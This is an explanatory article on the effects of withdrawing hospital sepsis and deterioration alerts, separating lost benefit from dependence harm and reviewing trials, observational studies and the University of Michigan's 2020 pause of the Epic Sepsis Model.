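# What happens when deployed predictive alerts are withdrawn

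## What counts as harm from removing an alert?

A predictive alert is a message from software that a dangerous event is likely or has begun, meant to make someone act. Hospitals use such alerts for sepsis and for patients whose condition is worsening on the ward. They are one kind of decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or advice at the point of care. A withdrawal is any end to an alert's use, whether planned or accidental, temporary or permanent. It may come after years of use, when the vendor ships a new version, a committee decides the alert is useless or unsafe, a data feed breaks, or the whole computer system goes down.

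People who say that withdrawal harms patients may mean either that the alert was saving lives or that staff had come to rely on it so heavily that the hospital is now worse off than if it had never bought the software. A simple comparison of deaths before and after removal cannot distinguish between the two.

### From vital signs to the bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and tissues. The World Health Organization, in *Sepsis* (2024), cites estimates of 48.9 million cases and 11 million related deaths worldwide, a fifth of all deaths. Treatment works best when it starts early, but the early signs (fever, a fast pulse, rapid breathing, confusion) also fit many milder illnesses. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose international panel writes the main treatment guidelines, calls sepsis a clinical diagnosis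 that no single biomarker can rule in or out, so someone has to suspect sepsis before it can be diagnosed.

Hospitals try to prompt that suspicion with an early warning score, which is computed from vital signs and sometimes other data and rises with a patient's risk of deterioration. The standard one in Britain is NEWS2, which a nurse can work out on paper. The Royal College of Physicians explains in *The National Early Warning Score* that it adds up points for six routine measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. The college's chart of thresholds, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), lists an urgent response for a total of 5 or 6, and an urgent or emergency response by a team with critical care skills for 7 or more.

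Newer systems do the same job with more data and less manual calculation. One of the most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the American health-records company Epic Systems. Its second version uses 66 features from the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, each health system picks its own threshold, and when a patient's score rises above it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis. A hospital can also run the model in silent mode, which records the scores without showing them to anyone.

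The alert can help a patient only if a nurse or doctor sees it, believes it and goes to the patient. The guidelines then advise taking blood cultures and measuring lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen). If sepsis is probable, they recommend antibiotics at once, ideally within an hour of recognition, and suggest intravenous fluids for patients whose circulation is failing. Even an accurate score changes nothing if the staff have already spotted the sepsis or ignore the alert.

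That accuracy has two parts, the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags (sensitivity) and the share of flagged patients who have sepsis (positive predictive value). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured both across 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the threshold at each site to give 60% sensitivity, and the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. At the University of Michigan, where it was 13%, about 41 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them and miss 16, and it would also flag about 165 patients who did not have sepsis.

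For patients whom the model flagged correctly, the score crossed the threshold before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site. This gave staff a chance to act earlier, but Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether they used the time well enough to prevent deaths.

### Three death rates

To say what removal does, one needs three death rates for the same hospital. M_on is the rate with the alert running. M_off is the rate after removal. M_never is the rate the hospital would have today, with today's patients, if it had never installed the alert. The withdrawal loss is the difference between the rates after removal and with the alert on, and it splits into two parts:

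M_off − M_on = (M_never − M_on) + (M_off − M_never)

M_never is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the equation holds for any numbers. The equation therefore isn't evidence about any real hospital, but it does separate the two claims. The term M_never − M_on is the lost benefit, the deaths that the alert was preventing and that occur once it is withdrawn. The term M_off − M_never is the dependence harm, the deaths beyond those the hospital would have had if it had never used the alert. If this second term is negative, the hospital has a retained benefit, an improvement that lasts after the alert is withdrawn.

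A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients at risk. If it had never used the alert, 10% of them would die (M_never). With the alert, 9% die (M_on), so the alert prevents ten deaths. Removing it could have at least three results.

| M_off | Deaths after removal | Withdrawal loss | Lost benefit | M_off − M_never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 95 | 5 | 10 | −5 (retained benefit) |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
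| 11% | 110 | 20 | 10 | +10 (dependence harm) |

If mortality after removal is 9.5%, five more patients die than if the alert had stayed on, so removal does harm in that sense. Mortality is still lower than if the hospital had never had the alert, perhaps because the staff learned from it. At 10%, ten more patients die than before, and it would be accurate to report that deaths rose after the hospital switched off its alert. But all ten deaths are lost benefit, because mortality has only returned to the level of similar hospitals without the alert. Dependence has done damage only at 11%, where it accounts for half of the twenty extra deaths.

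The rates before and after removal give the withdrawal loss, but not how it divides between lost benefit and dependence harm. In another hospital, where M_never was 11%, the same rise from 9% to 11% would be entirely lost benefit. Suppose instead that an alert prevents no deaths because it replaced a nurse's round that worked just as well, so M_on and M_never are both 10%. If nobody restarts the round after removal and the death rate rises to 11%, the whole loss is dependence harm, from removing an alert that a trial would have found worthless.

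### Why the old death rate will not do

M_never is the death rate the hospital would have today if it had never installed the alert, so the rate from before installation should not be used in its place. Suppose the invented hospital had a death rate of 12% in the year before installation, and better treatment since then would have lowered it to 10% with or without the alert. After removal, the rate is 11%. That looks like a lasting improvement on 12%, but it is ten more deaths per 1,000 patients than the correct baseline of 10%.

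Clinical practice can change even when the alert software does not. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* (Macy, McCormick and colleagues, 2021) studied two regions of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider. One region switched off a warning against giving cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, to patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. The warning was a simple rule, not a predictive alert, but measuring the effect of removing it poses the same problem. In the region that kept the warning, cephalosporins rose from 15.3% to 16.2% of these patients' antibiotic courses from one year to the next. Practice would probably change more over the longer period that a sepsis alert is in use.

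The imagined hospital that never had the alert would also have changed over time. It might have trained its nurses harder or bought a rival product, and M_never should include the effects of whatever it would have done. Nobody can observe this directly, so every estimate of dependence harm rests on an argument about what that hospital would have done.

Removing an alert can also raise the recorded death rate from sepsis without causing more deaths, because it can change which patients are counted. Researchers often identify sepsis from records of cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues, who did this, warn that alerts may change how often clinicians order both. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with sepsis die. If the alert is removed and 20 mild cases recover without anyone ordering a culture, the records show the same 10 deaths among only 80 patients, and the death rate rises from 10% to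 12.5%. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this problem but makes a small effect harder to detect.

Psychiatrists face a similar difficulty when a patient gets worse after stopping a drug, because the original illness may have returned or the body may be reacting to the loss of the drug. Kim (2026), in *The neuropsychopharmacology of treatment discontinuation*, calls telling these apart an open measurement problem. Withdrawal symptoms supposedly start within days and include new complaints, while the illness supposedly returns gradually with its old symptoms, but Kim notes that experts proposed these markers and nobody has validated them. *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs* defines rebound as a rapid return of the original symptoms, more intense than before treatment, that fades after days or weeks.

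The parallel between a ward and a nervous system is loose, but it suggests that M_off may change over time. Lost benefit should last as long as the alert is gone and nothing replaces it, while dependence harm could shrink as staff return to old habits. Studies of the first week and the first year might therefore correctly reach different answers.

### How dependence could arise

The most discussed route to harm is deskilling, in which clinicians who rarely have to spot sepsis unaided may get worse at it. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020) compare this with the effect of long calculator use on mental arithmetic in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*. Direct evidence from medical AI is scarce, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that provided any.

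Staff can also keep their skills but become less vigilant. A nurse who knows what sepsis looks like may look for it less often because the software is monitoring for it. Alerts can also displace manual checks. Sutton and colleagues point out that before decision support, hospitals relied entirely on their staff to double-check orders, and that software can create the impression that checking is now unnecessary or automatic. A ward might likewise drop its paper chart or its regular screening round. Finally, managers might cut staff or decline to hire, reasoning that the alert now does part of the work.

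These routes would reverse at different speeds. People might become vigilant again within a shift once they know the alert is off. Regaining lost skills takes practice, and refilling a post that the hospital abolished two years ago takes months.

Clinicians may also learn from working with an alert. Sutton and colleagues describe a "carry-over effect", in which users learn so much from a system that they may no longer need it. They think this is most likely with systems designed to educate. Organisational habits could also outlast an alert. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests that hospitals use a "sepsis huddle", in which a team gathers at the bedside after a positive screen. A hospital that set up huddles because of its alert could continue them with a paper score after the alert was removed.

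### Five ways for an alert to end

In a planned retirement, the hospital chooses the date and can warn staff in time for them to restart old checks, which should limit dependence harm. But hospitals presumably retire the alerts they consider least useful. Kaiser Permanente's southern region dropped its allergy warning after a literature review because the warning did not fit current evidence. If deaths do not rise after a retirement like that, it is weak evidence about the effect of losing an alert that works.

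Staff also get notice of a temporary pause, but if they expect the alert back next month, they have little reason to rebuild anything. The pause may end before skills could recover or managers could hire anyone, so it measures only the early part of M_off.

When one alert replaces another, patients may never go without one. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied moved from the first version of the Epic model to the second, and kept the old one running silently for comparison. Any change in deaths would reflect the difference between the two versions. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently at once, but they judged this infeasible because the sites "were dependent on these models for clinical care". "Dependent" could mean that the sites were getting a benefit they did not want to lose, or that they had let other safeguards lapse.

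The most worrying case is probably a fault that stops the alerts without anyone noticing. Staff can take the silence to mean that the patient is fine, and they have no reason to look harder or bring back a manual check. If dependence on alerts causes harm anywhere, it probably does so here.

In a whole-system outage, clinicians lose patient records, laboratory results and electronic orders as well as the alert, and any of those other losses could delay treatment. A rise in deaths during an outage is therefore weak evidence that losing the alert caused harm.

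### How researchers can compare

The cleanest design is a randomised withdrawal, in which every ward or hospital starts with the alert and a randomly chosen group loses it. Randomising whole wards makes more sense than randomising patients, because a nurse alerted to one patient may also watch the next one more closely. This design gives a fair estimate of M_off − M_on. It doesn't measure M_never, so splitting the loss requires another source, such as a recent trial of installing the alert in similar hospitals.

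In a crossover trial, each ward spends one period with the alert and one without, in random order, so it serves as its own comparison. A ward that has just lost the alert may behave differently from one that has never had it, and this carry-over complicates the comparison but helps in studying dependence. If no ward had the alert before the study, the wards that start without it provide M_never, and those that lose it halfway provide M_off. The difference between the two, after adjusting for changes between the periods, estimates the dependence term.

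An interrupted time series needs no randomisation. Researchers plot the death rate at many points before the removal, fit a trend, project it forward and measure how far later rates depart from it. The projection estimates M_on. A projection from the years before installation would estimate M_never, but it would be less reliable the further ahead it extended. With either projection, a new treatment protocol or a bad flu season that arrives in the same month as the removal can look like an effect of the alert.

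Difference-in-differences deals with part of that problem by adding a comparison group that kept the alert. It subtracts the comparison group's change from the change where the alert went, on the assumption that both would otherwise have moved in parallel. This suits a natural experiment, a change that nobody made for research but that still allows a comparison. In Macy and colleagues' study, cephalosporin use among patients with a penicillin allergy rose from 17.9% to 27.0% of courses where the warning went, a rise of 9.1 percentage points. Taking away the 0.9 points of drift in the other region leaves 8.2. (The published analysis was more careful, and also used patients without the allergy as a second comparison.)

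Deaths did not change significantly (estimated ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.13). Even with 4.2 million patients, the interval includes a 10% relative increase, the same as the rise from 10% to 11% in the invented hospital. Because the comparison region still had its warning, the study estimates the withdrawal loss. To estimate dependence harm, Macy and colleagues would have needed hospitals that never had the warning.

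## How much do sepsis and deterioration alerts help while they are on?

Nearly all the evidence on the lost benefit (M_never − M_on) comes from hospitals that were introducing an alert, because researchers there can compare patients with the alert to patients who never had it. Results range from no detectable effect to a third fewer deaths, and the randomised trials have produced conflicting results.

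### Randomised trials

The simplest design randomly assigns individual patients to live or silent alerts. At an American teaching hospital, software searched the records of ward patients for signs of infection, inflammation and failing organs. When a patient met the criteria, the software either paged a specialist nurse (and the treating doctors, for medical patients) or logged the alert silently, depending on the patient's assignment. Among 1,123 patients, doctors ordered new antibiotics within three hours for 35% of those with a live alert and 37% of those with a silent one. In the live group 6.2% died, compared with 6.8% in the silent group, a difference that chance could easily produce in a trial of this size.

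The alert had little opportunity to help because about two thirds of the patients were already on antibiotics when it fired, and in many of the true sepsis cases doctors had already made the diagnosis and started treatment. The trial was also smaller than the planned 3,000 hospital stays, because the hospital's quality committee stopped the randomisation early so that every eligible patient could have the alert.

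An older trial had a similar result. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital tools, describes how Bailey and colleagues (2013) tested a deterioration alert in a study of 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts identified patients at high risk, but sending these alerts to the nurse manager changed neither transfers to intensive care nor deaths.

SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals, was far larger. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) describes its stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without the intervention and groups of wards adopt it one after another in random order. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* set out nine groups of five wards. The alert ran silently on each ward until that ward's turn came, then became visible to staff.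 It fired when a patient had two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure, altered mental state) within 12 hours.

Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive care trials, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was visible, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) when it was silent. These raw figures show no benefit, but after adjustment for ward and calendar period, the relative risk of death with the alert visible was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), or about five fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions.

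In a stepped-wedge study, patients with the alert mostly arrive later than patients without it, which here meant later in the pandemic. Of the patients admitted under the visible alert, 11.8% had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Adjusting for this difference is right, but it means the whole benefit comes from the statistical model. If the model overestimates how much deadlier the later months would have been without the alert, it also overestimates how many lives the alert saved.

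The alert changed care. Within 12 hours, staff gave intravenous fluids to 14.4% of flagged patients when they could see the alert and 6.8% when they could not. Fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure with the alert on. But the adjusted odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher, those of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection (a gut infection that often follows antibiotics) 30% higher, and those of an emergency call for a collapsed patient 24% higher. These increases are odd for an intervention that cut deaths by 15%. On wards where the alert was supposed to be silent, nurses acknowledged it for 12% of flagged patients, most likely because patients moved between wards. This probably made any real effect look smaller.

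Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested a different kind of signal. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check more often and write more notes. The CONCERN model detects those patterns and shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units at four American hospitals to show the icon or not for a year, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The hazard ratio for death was 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778), so at any given moment in their stay, patients on units with the icon had a 36% lower risk of dying.

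This is a very large effect for an icon that interrupts nobody, and the way the researchers counted deaths may explain part of it. They counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, which excluded patients who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Such transfers were 25% more common with the icon. By the trial's adjusted ratios, the units with the icon had 181 first-event deaths, roughly 100 fewer than expected, and roughly 100 more transfers than expected. Most patients survive a move to intensive care, so the extra transfers are unlikely to account for the whole drop in deaths. Still, the fall in all hospital deaths may be smaller than 36%.

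The trial's estimated reduction in length of stay has also been revised downward. The 2024 preprint reported a length of stay 0.914 times that of usual care. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of randomised trials, gives the corrected ratio as 0.96.

More recent trials have been less encouraging. Scott and colleagues switched on a septic shock alert, based on two machine-learning models, site by site in random order. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026, 39.0% of patients received the early treatment that the trial measured in one condition and 38.9% in the other. The alert made no material difference to shock or to the time until antibiotics. In a 2026 trial by Keim-Malpass and colleagues, a screen displayed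 a risk score for patients in some beds and not in others. Yin and colleagues judge the result to be at high risk of bias because clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the display. The clinicians evidently did this because they thought the score was useful, but having sicker patients in those beds made it look worse.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for another randomised trial, which uses a stepped-wedge design to test an alert that predicts cardiac arrest.

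### Alerts introduced without randomisation

Most hospitals install alerts without randomising, so researchers look for a fair comparison in the records. One of the better comparisons comes from Kaiser Permanente, which introduced its Advance Alert Monitor, a system that predicts deterioration on the ward, at 19 hospitals on different dates. Escobar and colleagues (2020) compared patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold where the system was live with patients whose scores would have crossed it where it was not. After adjustment, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was live. Nurses at a remote centre screened every alert before telephoning the ward, so the estimate measures the combined effect of the software and the nurses.

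At the hospital Gallo and colleagues studied, a deterioration score above a set threshold triggered a huddle between nurse and physician. They compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. The two groups were nearly alike except that only the first got the huddle, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold was probably due to the alert. Among these patients, the huddle was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in escalations of care. This design is convincing for patients near the threshold but gives no estimate for the sickest, who are far above it. Fewer escalations are also not necessarily good. In the CONCERN trial, transfers to intensive care rose, and the researchers took this as a sign that help was arriving earlier.

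Honeyford and colleagues (2020) studied a sepsis alert in a London hospital network that ran silently, hidden from staff, before going live in phases. The odds of death were 24% lower when staff could see the alert. The same software identified patients in both periods, so making the alert visible could not change who counted as a case. Other things may still have changed when the alert went live. The researchers, quoted in Health Data Management's *Digital alert helps speeds sepsis treatment in test at London system*, write that they cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the alert and how much from other improvement work that it encouraged.

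*Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) extends this work to 718,000 patients in four English hospital groups between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death within 30 days were 5% to 12% lower after hospitals introduced sepsis screening. Once the researchers allowed for the existing downward trend, the reduction was significant in two of the three groups that had introduced a screening tool.

Austrian and colleagues (2018) ran an interrupted time series on 2,144 patients with sepsis in an American emergency department. The average hospital stay fell from 10.1 to 8.6 days after the department introduced the alert, but mortality did not change. One possible reason for the shorter stays is that alerts lead doctors to recognise milder cases, and these patients go home sooner regardless of treatment.

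The deep-learning model COMPOSER had a better result in two emergency departments in San Diego. Boussina and colleagues (2024) projected the earlier death rate forward and found that, after launch, mortality among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than projected (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The data covered only about five months with the alert on, and a mild winter or a change in staffing over those months could account for some of the difference.

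### Promptly confirmed alerts

TREWS is a machine-learning sepsis alert that asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss its warning. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients at five hospitals who had sepsis and whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Both groups had the alert, so this widely cited result does not measure the benefit of having one.

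Every patient in that comparison had the alert, so it compares fast responses with slow ones. The speed of the response isn't random. Clinicians can confirm a textbook case of sepsis in minutes, while a frail patient with heart failure and a vague history takes longer and is more likely to die however fast the response. Staff on a busy ward may be slow to confirm the alert and also slow with everything else. Patients who die within the three hours may never have had their alert confirmed, which puts their deaths in the slow group.

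Suppose an alert saves nobody, and a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis. Of these, 600 have an obvious case and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have a confusing case and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 30% of the confusing ones.

| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly confirmed | 480 | 120 | 72 | 12% |
| Not promptly confirmed | 120 | 280 | 68 | 17% |

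The death rate is five percentage points lower among patients with a prompt confirmation, although 140 patients would die with or without the alert. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between their patients, which should remove some of this bias, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. The bias could also make prompt confirmation look less helpful than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look worst.

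Even with perfect adjustment, the TREWS comparison would measure only the effect of responding quickly to an alert instead of slowly. Without an alert, some of the same patients would still get prompt treatment because a nurse noticed that they looked ill. Those patients gain nothing from the software, and the 3.3-point difference does not distinguish them from patients it saved. The result is therefore not an estimate of M_never − M_on, though it does suggest that an alert works better when staff act on it, which matters for running one.

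### Do before-and-after studies exaggerate?

Three reviews pool many of these studies into single estimates. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covered 36 studies of sepsis alerts, six of them randomised. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) covered 22 studies, only one randomised, with 19,580 patients in total. Yin and colleagues included only randomised trials and separated alerts that follow fixed rules from alerts that use a fitted predictive model. A ratio below 1 in the table favours the alert.

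| Review | Evidence | Ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Non-randomised studies | 0.69 (0.59 to 0.80) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Randomised trials | 0.85 (0.61 to 1.17) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Both combined | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.81) |
| Kim and colleagues | Emergency departments, nearly all non-randomised | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91) |
| Yin and colleagues | Rule-based alerts, randomised | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) |
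| Yin and colleagues | The same with SCREEN added | 0.86 (0.53 to 1.41) |
| Yin and colleagues | Predictive models, randomised | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) |

(The first four rows are relative risks and the last three are odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when deaths are uncommon.)

The first two rows are the most direct test of whether weaker designs inflate the benefit. The reduction in deaths was 31% in non-randomised studies and 15% in randomised trials, as would be expected if about half of the apparent benefit were bias. But the randomised trials were small, with between 142 and 1,123 patients each. By a rough calculation from the two published intervals, the ratio from the randomised trials is 1.23 times the ratio from the non-randomised studies, with a 95% interval from about 0.86 to 1.76. That interval includes 1, so the difference between the designs could be chance.

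The combined figure of 0.71 is not conclusive either. Zhang and colleagues used a Bayesian method that takes the non-randomised result as a starting belief and updates it with the trials. They write that this partly overcomes the bias of the weaker studies, but there is little sign of this in the results. Weighting each result by its precision gives the non-randomised studies about 82% of the total weight and reproduces the published figure almost exactly, so if those studies are biased, most of the bias remains in the combined figure.

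A before-and-after comparison also counts any improvement that would have happened anyway as an effect of the alert. At a Brazilian hospital described in *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis*, sepsis deaths fell from 29.0% in 2011 to 20.0% in 2013, with electronic screening in place throughout. With about 100 patients a year, some of that fall is noise, but a new alert launched in 2012 would have seemed very effective. Hospitals also tend to launch alerts together with staff training and new treatment protocols. Kim and colleagues note that most of the programmes they reviewed included such measures, so the ratio of 0.81 partly reflects their effect. Ten of the 22 studies did not use an electronic alert, and the ratio among those that did was 0.78.

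The bias can also make an alert look less effective than it is. In SCREEN, the benefit appeared only after adjustment, because the pandemic raised death rates in the later period. A hospital that installed an alert in early 2020 and compared its death rates before and after might well have concluded that the alert increased deaths.

Machine-learning alerts are the clearest example of how much the results depend on which studies are counted. Zhang and colleagues found that these alerts cut deaths by 44%, more than rule-based alerts did, but this figure came from at most four studies, and the only randomised one had 142 patients. In the randomised trials that Yin and colleagues pooled, the central estimate for predictive models is 1.22, where values above 1 indicate harm. Harm is a real possibility, since a trial of alerts for kidney injury recorded more deaths with the alert at its non-teaching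 hospitals. But the interval around 1.22 is wide enough to include a large benefit, and one of the two trials behind the estimate is the one in which staff moved sicker patients to the beds with the display.

The last three rows don't show that alerts are useless either. The main rule-based estimate comes entirely from the 1,123-patient trial at the teaching hospital. Yin and colleagues left SCREEN out of their main analysis because it counted deaths up to 90 days, and CONCERN because it mixed ordinary wards with intensive care. These exclusions are defensible, but they remove the two largest trials, which are also the two that reported fewer deaths. Adding SCREEN moves the estimate only to 0.86, with a much wider interval than SCREEN has alone, because the method allows the true effect of alerts to differ between hospitals, and two trials are too few to estimate how much it differs. Yin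 and colleagues rate their confidence in all of these comparisons as very low.

The evidence suggests that some alerts, more likely than not, have a modest benefit. SCREEN, the Kaiser study and the older randomised trials are consistent with a reduction in deaths of around 15% or less, but several well-run trials found that the alert did not change treatment. The reported reductions of 30% or more come from studies with weaker designs or, for CONCERN, from an unusual way of counting deaths.

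### From installation to removal

SCREEN's adjusted result amounts to one death prevented for every 206 patients screened (confidence interval 140 to 425). As a rough estimate, a hospital with 10,000 similar admissions a year that switched off a similar alert could expect about 49 more deaths a year (24 to 71). For the teaching hospital where doctors had usually acted before the alert fired, the best guess would be close to zero extra deaths.

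Either figure applies only if the alert still works as it did when researchers studied it, which may not be true after several years. Zhang and colleagues warn that machine-learning models lose accuracy as patients and clinical practice change. Staff who answered every page in the first year may ignore most of them by the fifth. Other care may also have improved. If nurses now screen every patient by hand, an alert that used to save lives may only duplicate what they already know. The benefit can also grow, for instance if a hospital starts assigning someone to respond to alerts.

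The results also apply only if the hospital removes what the researchers tested. Switching off the software at Kaiser while keeping the remote nurses would be a smaller change than the one Escobar and colleagues measured, and the nurses might find another way to choose whom to call about. CONCERN differs because its information starts with the staff. In *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti told Columbia University Irving Medical Center that the system would not work without the nurses' decisions and expertise. If a hospital removed the icon, presumably its nurses would still worry about the same patients, but the doctors would find out later.

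Under these conditions, a deployment study can estimate the lost benefit but not dependence harm or retained benefit. Those two depend on M_off, and almost all the patients without an alert in these studies were in places that had not yet received one. In SCREEN, every ward that changed went from a silent alert to a visible one, and none was scheduled to change back.

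## What happened when hospitals paused, retired or replaced alerts?

Hospitals switch alerts off outside trials, usually because staff are getting too many of them. What a hospital measures afterwards tends to depend on why it removed the alerts. For example, a committee that wants fewer interruptions counts those, and may never check whether patients did worse.

### The pause at Michigan

The University of Michigan was running the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model when COVID-19 arrived. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on such models, said nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable" (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The university paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

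The nurses' impression was probably right. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) took the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan, and counted one alert for each day a patient scored 6 or more. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

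Part of the explanation is that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This would raise the share of patients with an alert, but it can't explain the rise in the total number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,500 or so missing patients would have triggered an alert, the rest would have produced only 953 a day. The other 410 daily alerts came from new patients who were sicker, or from a model that scored COVID-19 patients badly because they differed from the patients it was built on (dataset shift).

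Judging the pause depends heavily on whether the extra alerts were accurate. If they were, Michigan lost its warnings just when it had the most patients in danger, but if they were mostly false, the pause spared exhausted nurses pointless work. The 24-hospital study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it can't show which was the case. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when there are too few staff to answer them, and that hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, so those responses may not suit patients with COVID-19.

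Nobody appears to have published data on how Michigan's patients fared during the pause. A simple comparison of deaths before and after would be useless because the pause coincided with the first wave of the pandemic. According to the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, the first version of the model was sending live alerts again by the time Michigan moved to the second version in late 2024.

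### What could the pause have cost?

Without outcome data, the best available guide is a study of how well the model worked at the same hospital shortly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means that it gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

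| Group | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Alert fired (score of 6 or more) | 6,971 |
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Sepsis, but the model missed it | 1,709 |
| Sepsis, and the model flagged it | 843 |
| Sepsis flagged by the model, without timely antibiotics from clinicians | 183 |

Most of these patients had nothing to lose from a pause. The 1,709 whom the model missed would get no alert whether it was on or off. Of the 843 whom it flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics. That leaves 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, for whom the alert might have told clinicians something they had not acted on. (MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) describes the 7% as a share of the patients whose diagnosis a clinician missed, but the denominator is all 2,552 patients with sepsis.)

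Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports Epic's reply that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that the model fired often but had only "minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

On any reading, 183 is the most patients the alert could have helped in this way, and it is far above the number of deaths. To save one of these patients, staff must take the alert seriously, although only about one in 38 stays with an alert belongs to this group. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the chance of sepsis after an alert at 12%, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of any kind. The alert must then lead to earlier antibiotics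 for a patient who would survive with earlier treatment but die with later treatment. Most patients with sepsis survive even with later treatment, and some die even with earlier treatment.

In the more recent Michigan data that Wong and colleagues collected, 9.9% of patients with sepsis died within 30 days. At that rate, roughly 18 of the 183 patients would die, and even a perfect response to every alert would save only some of them. The true number of deaths could well be higher, because patients who get antibiotics late probably die more often than average and the two studies define sepsis differently, but it would still be far below 183.

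The study covered ten and a half months, so 183 patients is about 17 a month. Michigan had live alerts on only some of its units, while the study used scores from across the hospital, so a pause would have removed warnings for fewer than 17 patients a month. But patients in April 2020 were much sicker than those in 2019, and nobody knows how many of them the model would have identified before their doctors did.

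The ceiling may also overstate the model's value. The first version's inputs included antibiotic orders, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that in a later Michigan study, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. Some of the 183 may have been patients whose doctors had ordered tests but had not yet started antibiotics, and those doctors would have learned little from an alert.

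The figure of 183 could also be too low. On the units with live alerts, alerts may have prompted some of the timely antibiotics, and those patients would count among the 660 who seemed not to need an alert. An alert can also help by prompting closer observation or earlier fluids, which a test based on antibiotics does not measure.

More importantly, the ceiling applies only to the lost benefit. Dependence on the alert would harm a different group, the patients whom clinicians would have caught if they had never had it. If nurses had become less vigilant, some patients like the 660 could go untreated for longer after a pause, and the total loss could exceed 183. This seems unlikely at Michigan, where the nurses had complained about the alert and it missed two thirds of cases, but the validation study can't rule it out.

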